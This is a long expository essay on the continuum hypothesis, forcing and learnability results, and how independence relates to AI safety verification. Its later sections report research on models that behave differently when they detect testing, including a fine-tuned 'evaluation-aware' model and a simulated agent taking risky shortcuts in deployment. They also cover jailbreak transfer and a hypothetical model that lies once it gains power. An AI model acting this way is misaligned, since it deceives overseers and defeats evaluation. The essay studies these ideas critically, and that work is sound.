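The safety of the consistency network and the continuum hypothesis (CH) are both independent of ZFC, but for different reasons. The network's safety is a statement about whole numbers, and its independence follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Two methods of building models of ZFC show that CH, which is about sets of real numbers, is independent. Neither method changes any fact about whole numbers, so CH makes no difference to what a network with given weights does. CH does matter for some theorems about learning, because they cover every possible learning rule, including rules that no computer could follow.

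### Gödel's model and Cohen's models

A set of whole numbers can encode the digits of a real number, and there are exactly as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger size, ℵ₂ for the one after that, and so on. A set is countable if its size is at most ℵ₀. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that the continuum, the set of all real numbers, has size ℵ₁.

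To show that ZFC can't refute CH, Gödel started with an arbitrary model and kept only the sets that he could define in stages. The first stage is empty. Each later stage adds every collection of existing sets that a formula can define in terms of those sets. After infinitely many stages, the next stage combines all the earlier ones, and the process continues. The sets that appear at some stage make up the constructible universe, L.

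Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC hold in L. CH also holds there. Every set of whole numbers in L appears within the first ℵ₁ stages, and each of those stages contains only countably many sets, so L contains only ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers.

Cohen's method, forcing, adds sets to a model instead of removing them, and it can add ℵ₂ new sets of whole numbers. It describes them through finite conditions, such as "7 is in A, 12 is not in A, and 7 is not in B". The new sets are generic, which roughly means that a fact is true of them if every condition can be extended to one that guarantees it. For example, A and B must be different sets, because each condition mentions only finitely many numbers and can always be extended by putting an unmentioned number in A and leaving it out of B. Cohen proved that the enlarged model still satisfies ZFC and that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are still different sizes in it.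 It has at least ℵ₂ sets of whole numbers, so CH is false there.

Both methods change which sets of whole numbers exist, but not the whole numbers themselves. All the whole numbers of the original model appear early in the construction of L, and forcing only adds new sets of existing numbers.

### Why CH proves nothing new about a network

In a statement of arithmetic, "for every" and "there is" refer only to whole numbers. A model of set theory, its version of L, and any model that forcing produces from it all have the same whole numbers, added and multiplied in the same way, so they agree on every such statement.

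If a system's weights have a finite description, claims about its behaviour, such as "the file assistant never issues a forbidden command" and "the file assistant answers every request", are statements of arithmetic, because whole numbers can encode the weights, the messages and each finite run. Gödel's and Cohen's methods cannot turn a model of set theory in which the assistant is safe into one in which it isn't, so they cannot show that its safety is independent.

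For the same reason, assuming CH doesn't help prove that the assistant is safe. Suppose someone has a proof from ZFC plus CH. All those axioms hold in L, so the assistant is safe in L. L has the same whole numbers as the surrounding universe, so the assistant is safe there too. This argument uses only ZF, so ZF alone proves the assistant safe, without CH or even the axiom of choice.

Assuming that CH is false doesn't help either. Forcing can extend any model of ZFC to one in which CH is false. If ZFC plus the negation of CH proves the assistant safe, then the assistant is safe in the extension and therefore in the original model. This holds for every model of ZFC, so by the completeness theorem ZFC alone proves the assistant safe.

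CH can't make such proofs much shorter, either. To remove it from a proof, we replace "for every set" with "for every set in L" and add proofs that the axioms hold in L. The new proof's length is at most polynomial in the original's. By contrast, the axiom "ZFC is consistent" can shorten proofs enormously, as it does for Con(n). The usual large cardinal axioms imply that ZFC is consistent, so, unlike CH, they prove the consistency network safe.

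### Weights with infinitely many digits

Mathematicians often treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers. A real number corresponds to a set of whole numbers, and forcing can add new sets of this kind to a model of set theory. One might therefore worry that a network could be safe in one model of set theory and unsafe in a larger one that contains new inputs.

In simple cases this can't happen. Suppose a network computes a continuous function and an output above 1 is forbidden. If some new input gives an output above 1, then so do all inputs close enough to it, including some with rational coordinates. Every model of set theory contains the rational numbers, so the original model already contained a counterexample.

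In 1961, Joseph Shoenfield proved a theorem that covers far more. It applies to statements with at most two blocks of quantifiers over real numbers, followed by a statement of arithmetic about those numbers. "For every real x there is a real y such that …" and "there is a real x such that for every real y …" both have this form. Shoenfield showed that such a statement has the same truth value in a model, in the model's version of L, and in every forcing extension of the model.

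"This network gives no forbidden output on any real input" needs one block of quantifiers, and "some choice of real weights makes the network safe on every input" needs two. If ZFC plus CH proves a statement of either form, then ZF proves it too, by the same argument as before.

For a single network whose real-valued weights w might not be in L, we can use a larger model, L[w], which is built the same way as L except that w is available from the start. CH holds in L[w], and Shoenfield's theorem still applies when the safety statement refers to w. The network is therefore safe in the original model exactly when it is safe in L[w], and forcing can't change whether it is safe.

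The theorem does not extend to statements with three blocks. For example, "Every set of whole numbers is in L" has three blocks and is true in L, but it becomes false after forcing adds a new set of whole numbers. Ordinary claims about what one network does rarely need three blocks. CH can't be classified by counting these blocks, because it quantifies over sets of real numbers.

We need the weights themselves, because a description of them may not be enough to decide safety. Suppose a network ignores its input and outputs its only weight, which is 1 if CH is true and 0 if it is false. If the output 1 is forbidden, ZFC can't settle whether the network described this way is safe. ZFC does prove that the network with weight 0 is safe and the one with weight 1 isn't, but it can't determine which of the two the description refers to. A file of trained weights contains the actual numbers, so this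 problem doesn't arise.

### A violation at a step that never comes

ZFC can't prove the consistency network safe, so by the completeness theorem, there is a model of ZFC in which the network accepts some input. If ZFC is consistent, the network actually accepts no input, so the model must contain "whole numbers" other than the ordinary ones.

We can obtain a model like this by adding a new symbol c to a consistent theory of the whole numbers, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on forever. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number is large enough to satisfy all the ones it uses. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. In that model c is a whole number greater than every ordinary one. Logicians call such numbers, and the models that contain them, nonstandard. The numbers c −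 1 and c − 2 are nonstandard too, and there is no smallest nonstandard number. This doesn't violate the theory's induction principle, because no formula in its language picks out exactly the ordinary numbers.

ZFC can't settle whether the 215-state Turing machine halts, so some model of ZFC contains a step at which it does. For any ordinary number n, the first n steps are the same in every model, because computing those steps proves what happens in them. If the machine really runs forever, the halting step in the model comes after every step that anyone could reach by counting. If that machine controlled a delete command, the model would contain a deletion that no real run would ever reach.

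CH can be true in one model of set theory and false in another even if both have the same whole numbers. But if a statement about a network with finitely written weights is true in one model and false in the other, at least one of them has nonstandard whole numbers. This difference also affects what people conclude when a question is independent of the axioms. Sterkenburg notes that most scholars in the foundations of mathematics think arithmetical questions have true answers even when the axioms don't settle them, because we have a clear conception of the ordinary whole numbers. Whether CH has a true answer is much more contentious.

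Taylor tries to construct a learning problem that is independent of ZFC even though it involves only algorithms. He takes a Turing machine whose halting ZFC can't settle, chooses a model of ZFC in which the machine halts, and lets c be one more than the number of steps it takes there. The hypotheses, the functions a learner can choose from, then depend on whether the machine has halted within c steps. But if the machine never really halts, c is nonstandard, and nobody can write a program that contains it.

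### A learning problem that depends on the continuum

CH matters in part of learning theory, the study of when a learner can generalise from a limited number of examples. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) gave the first example. *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019) is a later version of that paper.

Their problem is called EMX, for "estimating the maximum". Suppose a website owner knows which people each advert appeals to, but not who will visit. The owner observes some visitors and picks an advert that should appeal to as many future visitors as possible. In general, the problem has a set X, a family of subsets of X, and an unknown probability distribution P on X. The learner sees m independent random points from P and must output a set from the family whose probability is close to the highest possible. The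 family is EMX-learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some sample size m is enough to get within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever P is.

Let X be the interval [0,1] and let the family be all its finite subsets. P can be any distribution concentrated on countably many points. Finite sets can capture as close to all of P's probability as we like, so the highest possible value is 1. With ε = δ = 1/3, the learner must output a finite set that captures more than two-thirds of the probability, and must succeed at least two times out of three. It can't just output the points it has seen, because if P is uniform on a million points, a sample of 100 captures at most 0.01% of the probability.

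Ben-David and colleagues translate the problem into a game. Alice gets a finite set S of points from X and sends Bob at most k of them. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of S. If they agree on a strategy that always works, the paper calls it a monotone compression scheme of size k. When X is the set of whole numbers, one point is enough. Alice sends the largest number in S, say 40, and Bob answers with 0, 1, 2, …, 40.

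The proof has four steps:

1. A compression scheme gives a learner. The learner applies Bob's rule to every group of at most k points in its sample and outputs all the resulting points together. To see why this works, imagine drawing m + 1 points and hiding one at random. Alice could compress all m + 1 of them to some k points. Unless the hidden point is one of those k, the learner can see all k of them, and Bob's rule then gives a set that contains the hidden point. So the learner misses a new point with probability at most k/(m + 1).
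2. A learner gives a compression scheme. Suppose a learner succeeds with d sample points when ε = δ = 1/3. Take a set S of more than 3d/2 points and let P be uniform on S. A sample of d points covers less than two-thirds of S, so the learner must sometimes output a point of S that it hasn't seen. Alice can leave that point out, because Bob can recover it by running the learner on every possible sample from the points he receives. So for some m, Alice can always compress m + 1 points to m.
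3. Compression is possible for the smaller infinite sizes. If X has size ℵ₁, we can order it so that each point has only countably many points before it. Alice and Bob agree on such an order and, for each point x, on a numbered list of the points before x. Alice sends the last point of S in the order, which we can call x. The rest of S is on x's list, and she also sends whichever of those points is furthest down it. Bob answers with x and the list up to that place, which is a finite set. For size ℵ₂ the same idea takes three points, and for size ℵₖ it takes k + 1.
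4. Each larger size needs an extra point. Suppose Alice can compress any k + 1 points of X to k, and Y is an infinite subset of X with a smaller size. Bob's answers to messages from Y are all finite, so together they contain no more points than Y has. Some point x of X is therefore in none of them. If Alice gets x together with k points of Y, she has to send x, because Bob would never recover it otherwise. That leaves her only k − 1 of the points from Y, so on Y she can compress k points to k − 1. If X has size ℵₖ or more, we can repeat this until Alice compresses one point of an infinite set to none. Bob would then have to name a finite set that contains every point of an infinite set, which is impossible.

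So Alice can compress k + 1 points to k exactly when the size of X is at most ℵₖ₋₁. The next table shows the sample sizes that follow from step 1 for ε = δ = 1/3. With k-point messages, 9k − 1 sample points are enough. The learner then misses at most 1/9 of the probability on average, so the chance that it misses 1/3 or more is at most 1/3.

| Size of X | Points Alice must send | Sample size that is enough |
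|---|---|---|
| Finite | 0 | 0 |
| ℵ₀ | 1 | 8 |
| ℵ₁ | 2 | 17 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 | 26 |
| ℵ_ω or larger | No fixed number works | None |

Here ℵ_ω is the smallest size greater than ℵₙ for every finite n. The finite subsets of [0,1] are therefore EMX-learnable exactly when the continuum is smaller than ℵ_ω. ZFC doesn't settle whether this holds, because the continuum is ℵ₁ in L and forcing can make it larger than ℵ_ω.

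If the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true, 17 sample points are enough to learn the finite sets. If the continuum is ℵ₂, CH is false but the finite sets are still learnable, so CH implies learnability but isn't equivalent to it. CH is equivalent to the existence of a compression scheme of size two.

Ben-David and colleagues also compare two models of set theory that have the same real numbers. CH holds in one, while in the other the continuum is larger than ℵ_ω. The model with CH has extra functions, including the orderings that Alice and Bob need, but no extra points or finite sets. This comparison also shows that no quantity like the VC dimension can determine which families are EMX-learnable. The VC dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and ordinary classification is learnable exactly when this number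 is finite. Three points and eight functions are enough to show that the VC dimension is at least 3, for example. Evidence of this kind is the same in both models, but EMX-learnability differs between them.

### Learners that no computer could run

The axiom of choice guarantees the ordering in step 3 but doesn't give a way to compute it, and Hart proves that there is no way to compute it. Suppose Alice compresses every pair of numbers to one of the two, and her choice varies continuously with the pair. If she drops the larger number from one pair, she also drops the larger number from all nearby pairs. We can move any pair to any other without the two numbers meeting, so she drops the larger number from every pair. Her message is then 0.3 for {0.3, 0.4}, for {0.3, 0.41} and for infinitely many other pairs, and no finite answer from Bob can contain them all.

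Hart extends the argument to more points and to all Borel functions. These include every continuous function and everything we can get from those by repeatedly taking limits of sequences. Every function that a program or a neural network computes is a Borel function. ZFC therefore proves that no Borel function learns the finite subsets of [0,1], whatever the size of the continuum. Hart concludes that the title of the 2019 paper should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

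Taylor considers two changes to the definition, which lead to opposite answers. If the learner has to be an algorithm, the finite subsets of [0,1] aren't learnable. If the learner can be any function but X contains only computable real numbers, whose digits a program can produce, then X is countable and one-point messages are enough. Nobody could program this strategy, though, because no algorithm can list the computable real numbers. On a computer that stores each number in 16 bits, X has at most 65,536 members, and the learner can output all of them without seeing any examples.

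Ben-David and colleagues accept that their case may not arise in practice, but they present it as a problem with the standard definitions. Sterkenburg recounts that they later traced the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a learning function instead of a learning algorithm. The two sides disagree about whether "learnable" should cover rules that nobody can carry out. I see no sign in these exchanges that they disagree about any theorem.

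### Later results with the same dependence

More recent papers find this dependence in problems closer to mainstream learning theory. In a bandit problem, a learner tries options one at a time, sees the reward of each, and must find an option that is nearly the best. The learner knows only that the reward function belongs to a certain class. Hanneke and Yang, in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, showed that for some classes ZFC doesn't settle whether a learner can do this. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* notes that the rewards in their class are deterministic, and studies noisy rewards instead.

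A learning problem can lack a combinatorial dimension that characterises learnability without set theory being involved. Brukhim and Pacchiano (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no such dimension exists for bandit learning, even for finite classes, where the size of the continuum is irrelevant.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) lists further examples. One is proper multiclass learning, from *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025). "Multiclass" means there can be more than two labels, and "proper" means the learner must output a member of the given class. Those earlier results build on EMX and compression, while the 2026 paper uses a different method and a class with a VC dimension of only two.

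In positive-only learning, the learner sees only examples that belong to the target set, but false positives still count as errors. The class in the 2026 paper is built from a set A of size ℵ_ω and a separate list of markers b₁, b₂, b₃, …. Its hypotheses are the single points and the sets hⱼ = A ∪ {bⱼ}. Suppose all the examples come from A and are spread over many points. A single point would miss nearly all of the target, so the learner has to output some hⱼ, but it can't tell from the sample whether bⱼ belongs to the target.

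A randomised learner can choose among 100 markers at random, so that it includes any particular wrong one only 1% of the time. A deterministic learner has to get this variation from the sample, and whether it can do so depends on the size of A:

- If A is no larger than the continuum, we can assign a different real number to each point of A. The learner goes through a fixed list of the rational numbers and takes the first one with enough of the sample on each side. It then chooses j from that rational number's place in the list and the number of sample points below it. In a large sample any exact count is unlikely, so any particular marker is too. (If one point makes up nearly the whole sample, the learner outputs just that point.)
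- If A is large enough, a theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado applies. For any deterministic learner and any sample size n, it gives an infinite subset of A on which the learner treats all samples of n different points alike. If the learner always outputs a single point there, it misses most of the target. If it always outputs the same hⱼ, it fails when the target has a different marker and bⱼ is a common negative example.

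Under the generalised continuum hypothesis, which extends CH to all infinite sizes, ℵ_ω is large enough for the second case, so no deterministic learner exists. Forcing can then add more than ℵ_ω real numbers. This leaves the points of A and the hypotheses unchanged but makes A smaller than the continuum, so a deterministic learner exists. In the EMX problem, a larger continuum has the opposite effect and makes learning impossible.

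ZFC proves that, on any set smaller than ℵ_ω, deterministic learnability in this setting is equivalent to three combinatorial conditions holding together, one of which is a finite VC dimension. Every countable set is smaller than ℵ_ω, including the set of all texts and the set of all digital images.

### Independence without the continuum

Learnability can also be independent of ZFC when everything involved is computable. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, constructs a class of yes-or-no functions on the whole numbers that achieves what Taylor's example was meant to. The construction assigns a pair of ZFC theorems to each whole number so that every pair occurs. The class contains exactly the functions that have the value 1 at only finitely many numbers, and only at numbers where one theorem in the pair is the negation of the other.

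If ZFC is consistent, no pair is contradictory and the class contains only the function that is always 0, which is trivial to learn. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so infinitely many pairs are contradictory. The class can then label arbitrarily many points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. The class is learnable exactly when ZFC is consistent, and a consistent ZFC can't prove that the class is learnable.

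Caro uses a similar class to show that learnability is algorithmically undecidable. The class is defined from a Turing machine M, and its functions again have only finitely many 1s. A function in the class can be 0 or 1 at n if M is still running after n steps, but must be 0 if M has halted by then. The VC dimension is K if M halts after K steps and infinite if M never halts. An algorithm that could tell from a class's program whether the class is learnable would therefore solve the halting problem. Sterkenburg uses Rice's theorem to prove a more general version that covers many definitions of learnability.

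For computable classes like these, "the VC dimension is finite" is a statement of arithmetic. It means that for some number d, no set of d points can receive every possible labelling from the class. CH therefore has no effect on whether it is true, and if two models of ZFC differ on it, at least one of them has nonstandard natural numbers.

### From learning rules to given weights

The results that depend on the continuum hypothesis all concern whether a suitable function from samples to hypotheses exists, when any function is allowed and the set of possible examples is uncountable. A developer checking the file assistant has a single network and doesn't need to find such a function. Ben-David and colleagues' two models of set theory have the same real numbers but differ on EMX learnability. Both contain this network, and it gives the same outputs in both.

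The same is true of a particular training program. "This program never produces a network that fails our test" is a Π1 statement if a computer can carry out the test. Whether the program learns a given computable class from digital data is more complicated, because the question involves every probability distribution. But real numbers can encode these distributions, and the question uses only one block of quantifiers over them, so Shoenfield's theorem applies.

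CH could matter to a safety question about arbitrary functions of exact real numbers. Suppose an auditor sees a random sample of the inputs a deployed network receives and must use it to choose a finite list of test inputs that covers more than two-thirds of future traffic. If the inputs are exact real numbers and any function from samples to lists counts as an auditor, this is the EMX problem, and ZFC doesn't settle whether any fixed sample size is enough. Actual inputs have limited precision and length, so a complete list of them is finite, and the auditor's difficulty is that it is far too long to test.

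## When the specification does not settle the behaviour

The continuum hypothesis (CH) makes no difference to what a given network does, but it has a close counterpart in AI safety. A specification lists requirements as ZFC lists axioms, and each system that meets the requirements corresponds to a model of ZFC. An underdetermined behaviour, which some compliant systems show and others don't, corresponds to CH.

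As in logic, a behaviour follows from the specification if every compliant system shows it. We can prove that the specification leaves a behaviour open by finding two compliant systems that differ on it, as Gödel and Cohen did with models of ZFC. If two requirements contradict each other, no system can comply, just as an inconsistent theory has no models.

### Two networks that meet the same specification

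Suppose the file assistant uses a tiny network to decide whether to delete a file in its folder. The input x₁ is 1 if nobody has opened the file for a year and 0 otherwise. The input x₂ is 1 if an employee has marked the file as important and 0 otherwise. The network computes

ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂),

where w is a weight, and the assistant deletes the file if the result is above 0.5. The specification says to delete old files that nobody has marked and to keep every file that someone has opened in the past year. It doesn't mention old files that are marked as important.

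| x₁ (old) | x₂ (marked) | Specification | Network with w = 1 | Network with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Keep | 0, keeps | 0, keeps |
| 0 | 1 | Keep | 0, keeps | 0, keeps |
| 1 | 0 | Delete | 1, deletes | 1, deletes |
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 0, keeps | 1, deletes |

Both networks comply, and they differ only on the last row. So the specification doesn't determine whether the assistant keeps old marked files, and no test on the three specified inputs can tell the two networks apart. Every network of this form with w ≥ 0 complies, but anyone who can read w can tell whether it keeps old marked files, because it does so exactly when w is at least 0.5.

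Training on the specified cases doesn't determine w either. In two of them x₂ is 0, so w has no effect. In the third, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and the output is 0 for every positive w. The usual training method makes small changes to the weights that reduce the error. No small change to w reduces the error here, so w keeps its starting value. If that value is a random number between 0 and 1, about half of the trained networks will delete old marked files.

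The parallel with CH stops here. Set theorists have many models of ZFC and no agreed way to single one out as the real universe of sets. The company has one network, which is one model of its specification, and the value of w is in a file on its computers. The specification doesn't settle what should happen to old marked files, but the weights and the rest of the system determine what this network will do with them. In a large network, no single weight is enough to determine that behaviour, and working it out may be infeasible.

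### How much training leaves open

Developers rarely write down a requirement for every input. They usually choose an architecture and training data, train a network, and check its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they did not train on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat this whole procedure as the specification. They call it underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. These networks may behave very differently on other data.

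One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns. Each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data determine only that difference. β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a rate of 0.25, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But infections peak at about 15% of the population with D = 4 and about 53% with D = 20.

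D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network several times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that accuracy on held-out data stayed the same, then gave the networks harder tests. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photos only weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

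Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than the one in the table, where the two networks agree on every specified input. On average, any two of the fifty classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of the photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

The same happened with language. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 networks to rate how similar two sentences are, and the ratings from all of them agreed well with human ratings. They then measured whether each network rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

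Later work has found similar effects in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports on a speech recognition model adapted six times with different seeds. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

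Training can also determine one behaviour but not another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. In all three runs the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the choice of seed changed the scores more than any change to the data or training recipe did.

The most direct evidence about safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it should refuse. Chang and colleagues pretrained billion-parameter models on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each, then gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked on which models.

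| What two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different data | 0.779 |

A second pretraining run on the same data produces a model with noticeably different weak points, and changing the data as well changes them little further. The data matter more for a model's overall failure rate, where they account for roughly half of the variation between models.

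Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds are, probably because the processors don't always add numbers in the same order. So even a training recipe that includes the seed doesn't determine which jailbreaks will work, and finding out requires examining the trained model.

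It isn't clear how far this extends to the largest models, because repeating their pretraining would be extremely expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs for studying this question, but its largest models have only 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Scale may therefore reduce the differences, at least on ordinary text.

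### Gaps in written specifications

A model that answers a jailbreak usually violates its developer's written rules, so these experiments show gaps in the training rather than in the rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined the rules themselves by generating several hundred thousand requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests.

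Those twelve models came from four companies with different rules. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five OpenAI models is closer to the case of the two small networks, because OpenAI trained all five to follow one published specification. They took 1,000 requests on which the five models disagreed strongly and had three AI judges check every response against the specification. For 17.9% of the requests, a majority of the judges found all five responses compliant. If the judges are right, the specification allows very different answers to these requests.

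For another 5.1%, the judges found all five responses non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 1.1% for randomly chosen requests. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these cases to principles that contradict each other, like the axioms of an inconsistent theory, so no response could satisfy all of them.

The judges agreed only moderately, and they often disagreed because they read the same principle differently. In logic, everyone can agree on whether a structure satisfies the group axioms, but people can disagree about which systems comply with a specification in ordinary English. When they do, it is also unclear which behaviours the specification leaves open.

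Systems can also agree on behaviour that the specification leaves open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks whose descriptions were missing details. On one set of short Python problems, all ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. A developer who saw ten matching programs might wrongly conclude that the description had settled what the program should do, when the model had picked the same interpretation every time.

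### What tests cannot distinguish

Several authors argue that nobody can verify a system's alignment because tests can't distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one that passes them all. It matters whether such an argument is about test results or weights, because the two small networks give the same results on all specified inputs but have different weights.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where systems follow different norms but produce the same test results. The main theorem assumes that testers see only finitely many interactions, and that two systems behave the same way in all of these but differently in some others. Its conclusion, that the tests can't distinguish the two systems, is correct but follows almost immediately from these assumptions.

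The theorem also allows a system to respond to signs that it is being tested. The proof doesn't need this, as the two small networks show, but it makes the problem more worrying. In a simulated example, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The bridge across the lava always has guardrails in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In testing, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 episodes and the other in 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%.

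Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned a small language model to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was in real use. On new requests, it got every label right when this was worded as in training, but only 15.9% right when the wording changed. Building a model that switches in this way is therefore easy, although a tester who changed the wording would have noticed something odd. The experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the training examples explicitly taught the switch.

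Santos-Grueiro also shows that the probability of any action can differ between testing and real use by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information, measured with natural logarithms, that a system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Making tests look more like real use lowers this limit, but it can't rule out a trigger that turns up once in a million conversations, because such a trigger hardly changes the average probability of an action.

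None of this shows that the weights are insufficient. The reckless agent's rule about guardrails is part of its program, where anyone could read it. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem limits only tests of inputs and outputs, and that evidence about a model's internal states could tell the two systems apart.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, draws a stronger conclusion. Call a verifier sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal's second theorem states that no sound and tractable verifier is complete. The proof has three steps:

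1. A tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs.
2. Some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of those inputs.
3. The verifier must therefore give both systems the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

Step 3 holds only if the verifier learns about a system by running it. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and the two systems have different weights. In the paper's running example, each system has a single weight θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 on every input above θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is always right, without trying any inputs.

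For large networks, the theorem may still be true for another reason. Agarwal's first theorem relies on the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, which alone rules out a sound, complete and tractable verifier if P ≠ NP. But if P = NP, a fast verifier could use the weights to decide the standard properties of ReLU networks, so the second theorem doesn't establish the independent barrier that Agarwal claims would remain.

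Agarwal's experiment also shows that a network's weights can be used to prove a property for infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier calculated bounds on a small network's output from its weights, and proved the property for boxes of inputs that covered up to 49% of the region of interest.

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) makes a similar argument without mathematics. He compares two rules a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit everything researchers could have observed before that date, so Arvan concludes that no research could have shown which one a model had learned. The date has passed, but the argument works equally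 well with a later one.

Arvan is right that passing tests doesn't rule out the second rule. Testers can do a little better than he suggests, though. A network with fixed weights has no clock and must get the date from its input, so testers can put a later date in the input. But the lying could depend on some other cue, and there are too many possible cues to test them all.

The two rules require different outputs in some situations, so no network can follow both, whatever its weights. Arvan extends his conclusion to interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, because researchers observe those workings in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. This is a fair objection to an interpretation based on a sample of the network's activity. It doesn't apply to a proof from the weights that covers every input, like the one for w above, although nobody has such a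 proof for a large language model's honesty.

Arvan has a stronger point about systems that keep learning after release, since a proof about today's weights may not hold for tomorrow's.

### Adding a requirement or assuming a fact

For the company with the file assistant, "adding an axiom" could mean adding "keep files that are marked as important" to the specification, or it could mean assuming that the network already keeps such files.

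Adding the requirement is a choice about what to demand. The new requirement may be unwise, or it may conflict with another one, but it can't be false. Once the company adds it, the network with w = 0 no longer complies and the network with w = 1 still does. Neither network behaves any differently. In the same way, adding the commutative law to the group axioms excludes the symmetries of the triangle without changing how they combine. (If an assistant reads its specification as part of its prompt, editing the text also changes its input, so its behaviour may change, though not necessarily as the editor intended.)

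If the company assumes that the network keeps marked files, it is correct if w is at least 0.5 and loses files if it isn't. This assumption is easy to confuse with a requirement, because the same sentence can express both. A manager who reads "the assistant keeps marked files" in the new specification may take it as a description of the assistant in use, even though nobody has checked w.

Mathematicians disagree about which of these acts is more like adopting CH. A pluralist sees it as a choice, much like adding a requirement, while someone who shares Gödel's view sees it as a claim that could be wrong. This disagreement does not arise for the file assistant, because the company decides what to demand and the value of w determines what the network does.

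Facts about behaviour don't determine what the company should demand, either. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies David Hume's point that purely factual premises never imply what ought to be done. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. If employees rarely complain when the assistant deletes an old marked file, they may not mind, or they may not have noticed.

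Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and argues that no specification can fully capture harm. The central theorem assumes this conclusion, because it takes harm to be external to the specification and therefore to contain information that the specification lacks. A specification can be complete in a small enough setting, and one more line would cover all four rows of the table above. But Young's example from medicine shows why people may disagree about what such a line should say. Doctors who must treat either one patient with severe injuries or five with moderate ones can agree about every medical fact and still disagree about which choice does less harm.

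## Whether to adopt an unproved safety property as an assumption

If a claim about what a machine does is independent of ZFC, that is sometimes enough to determine whether the claim is true, which is not the case for the continuum hypothesis (CH). This difference matters to a company that has neither a proof nor a counterexample for its file assistant's safety. The company might want to treat safety as a fact from now on, much as some set theorists are willing to add an axiom that settles CH. They are willing to do so because neither CH nor its negation conflicts with ZFC (if ZFC is consistent).

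### What independence implies

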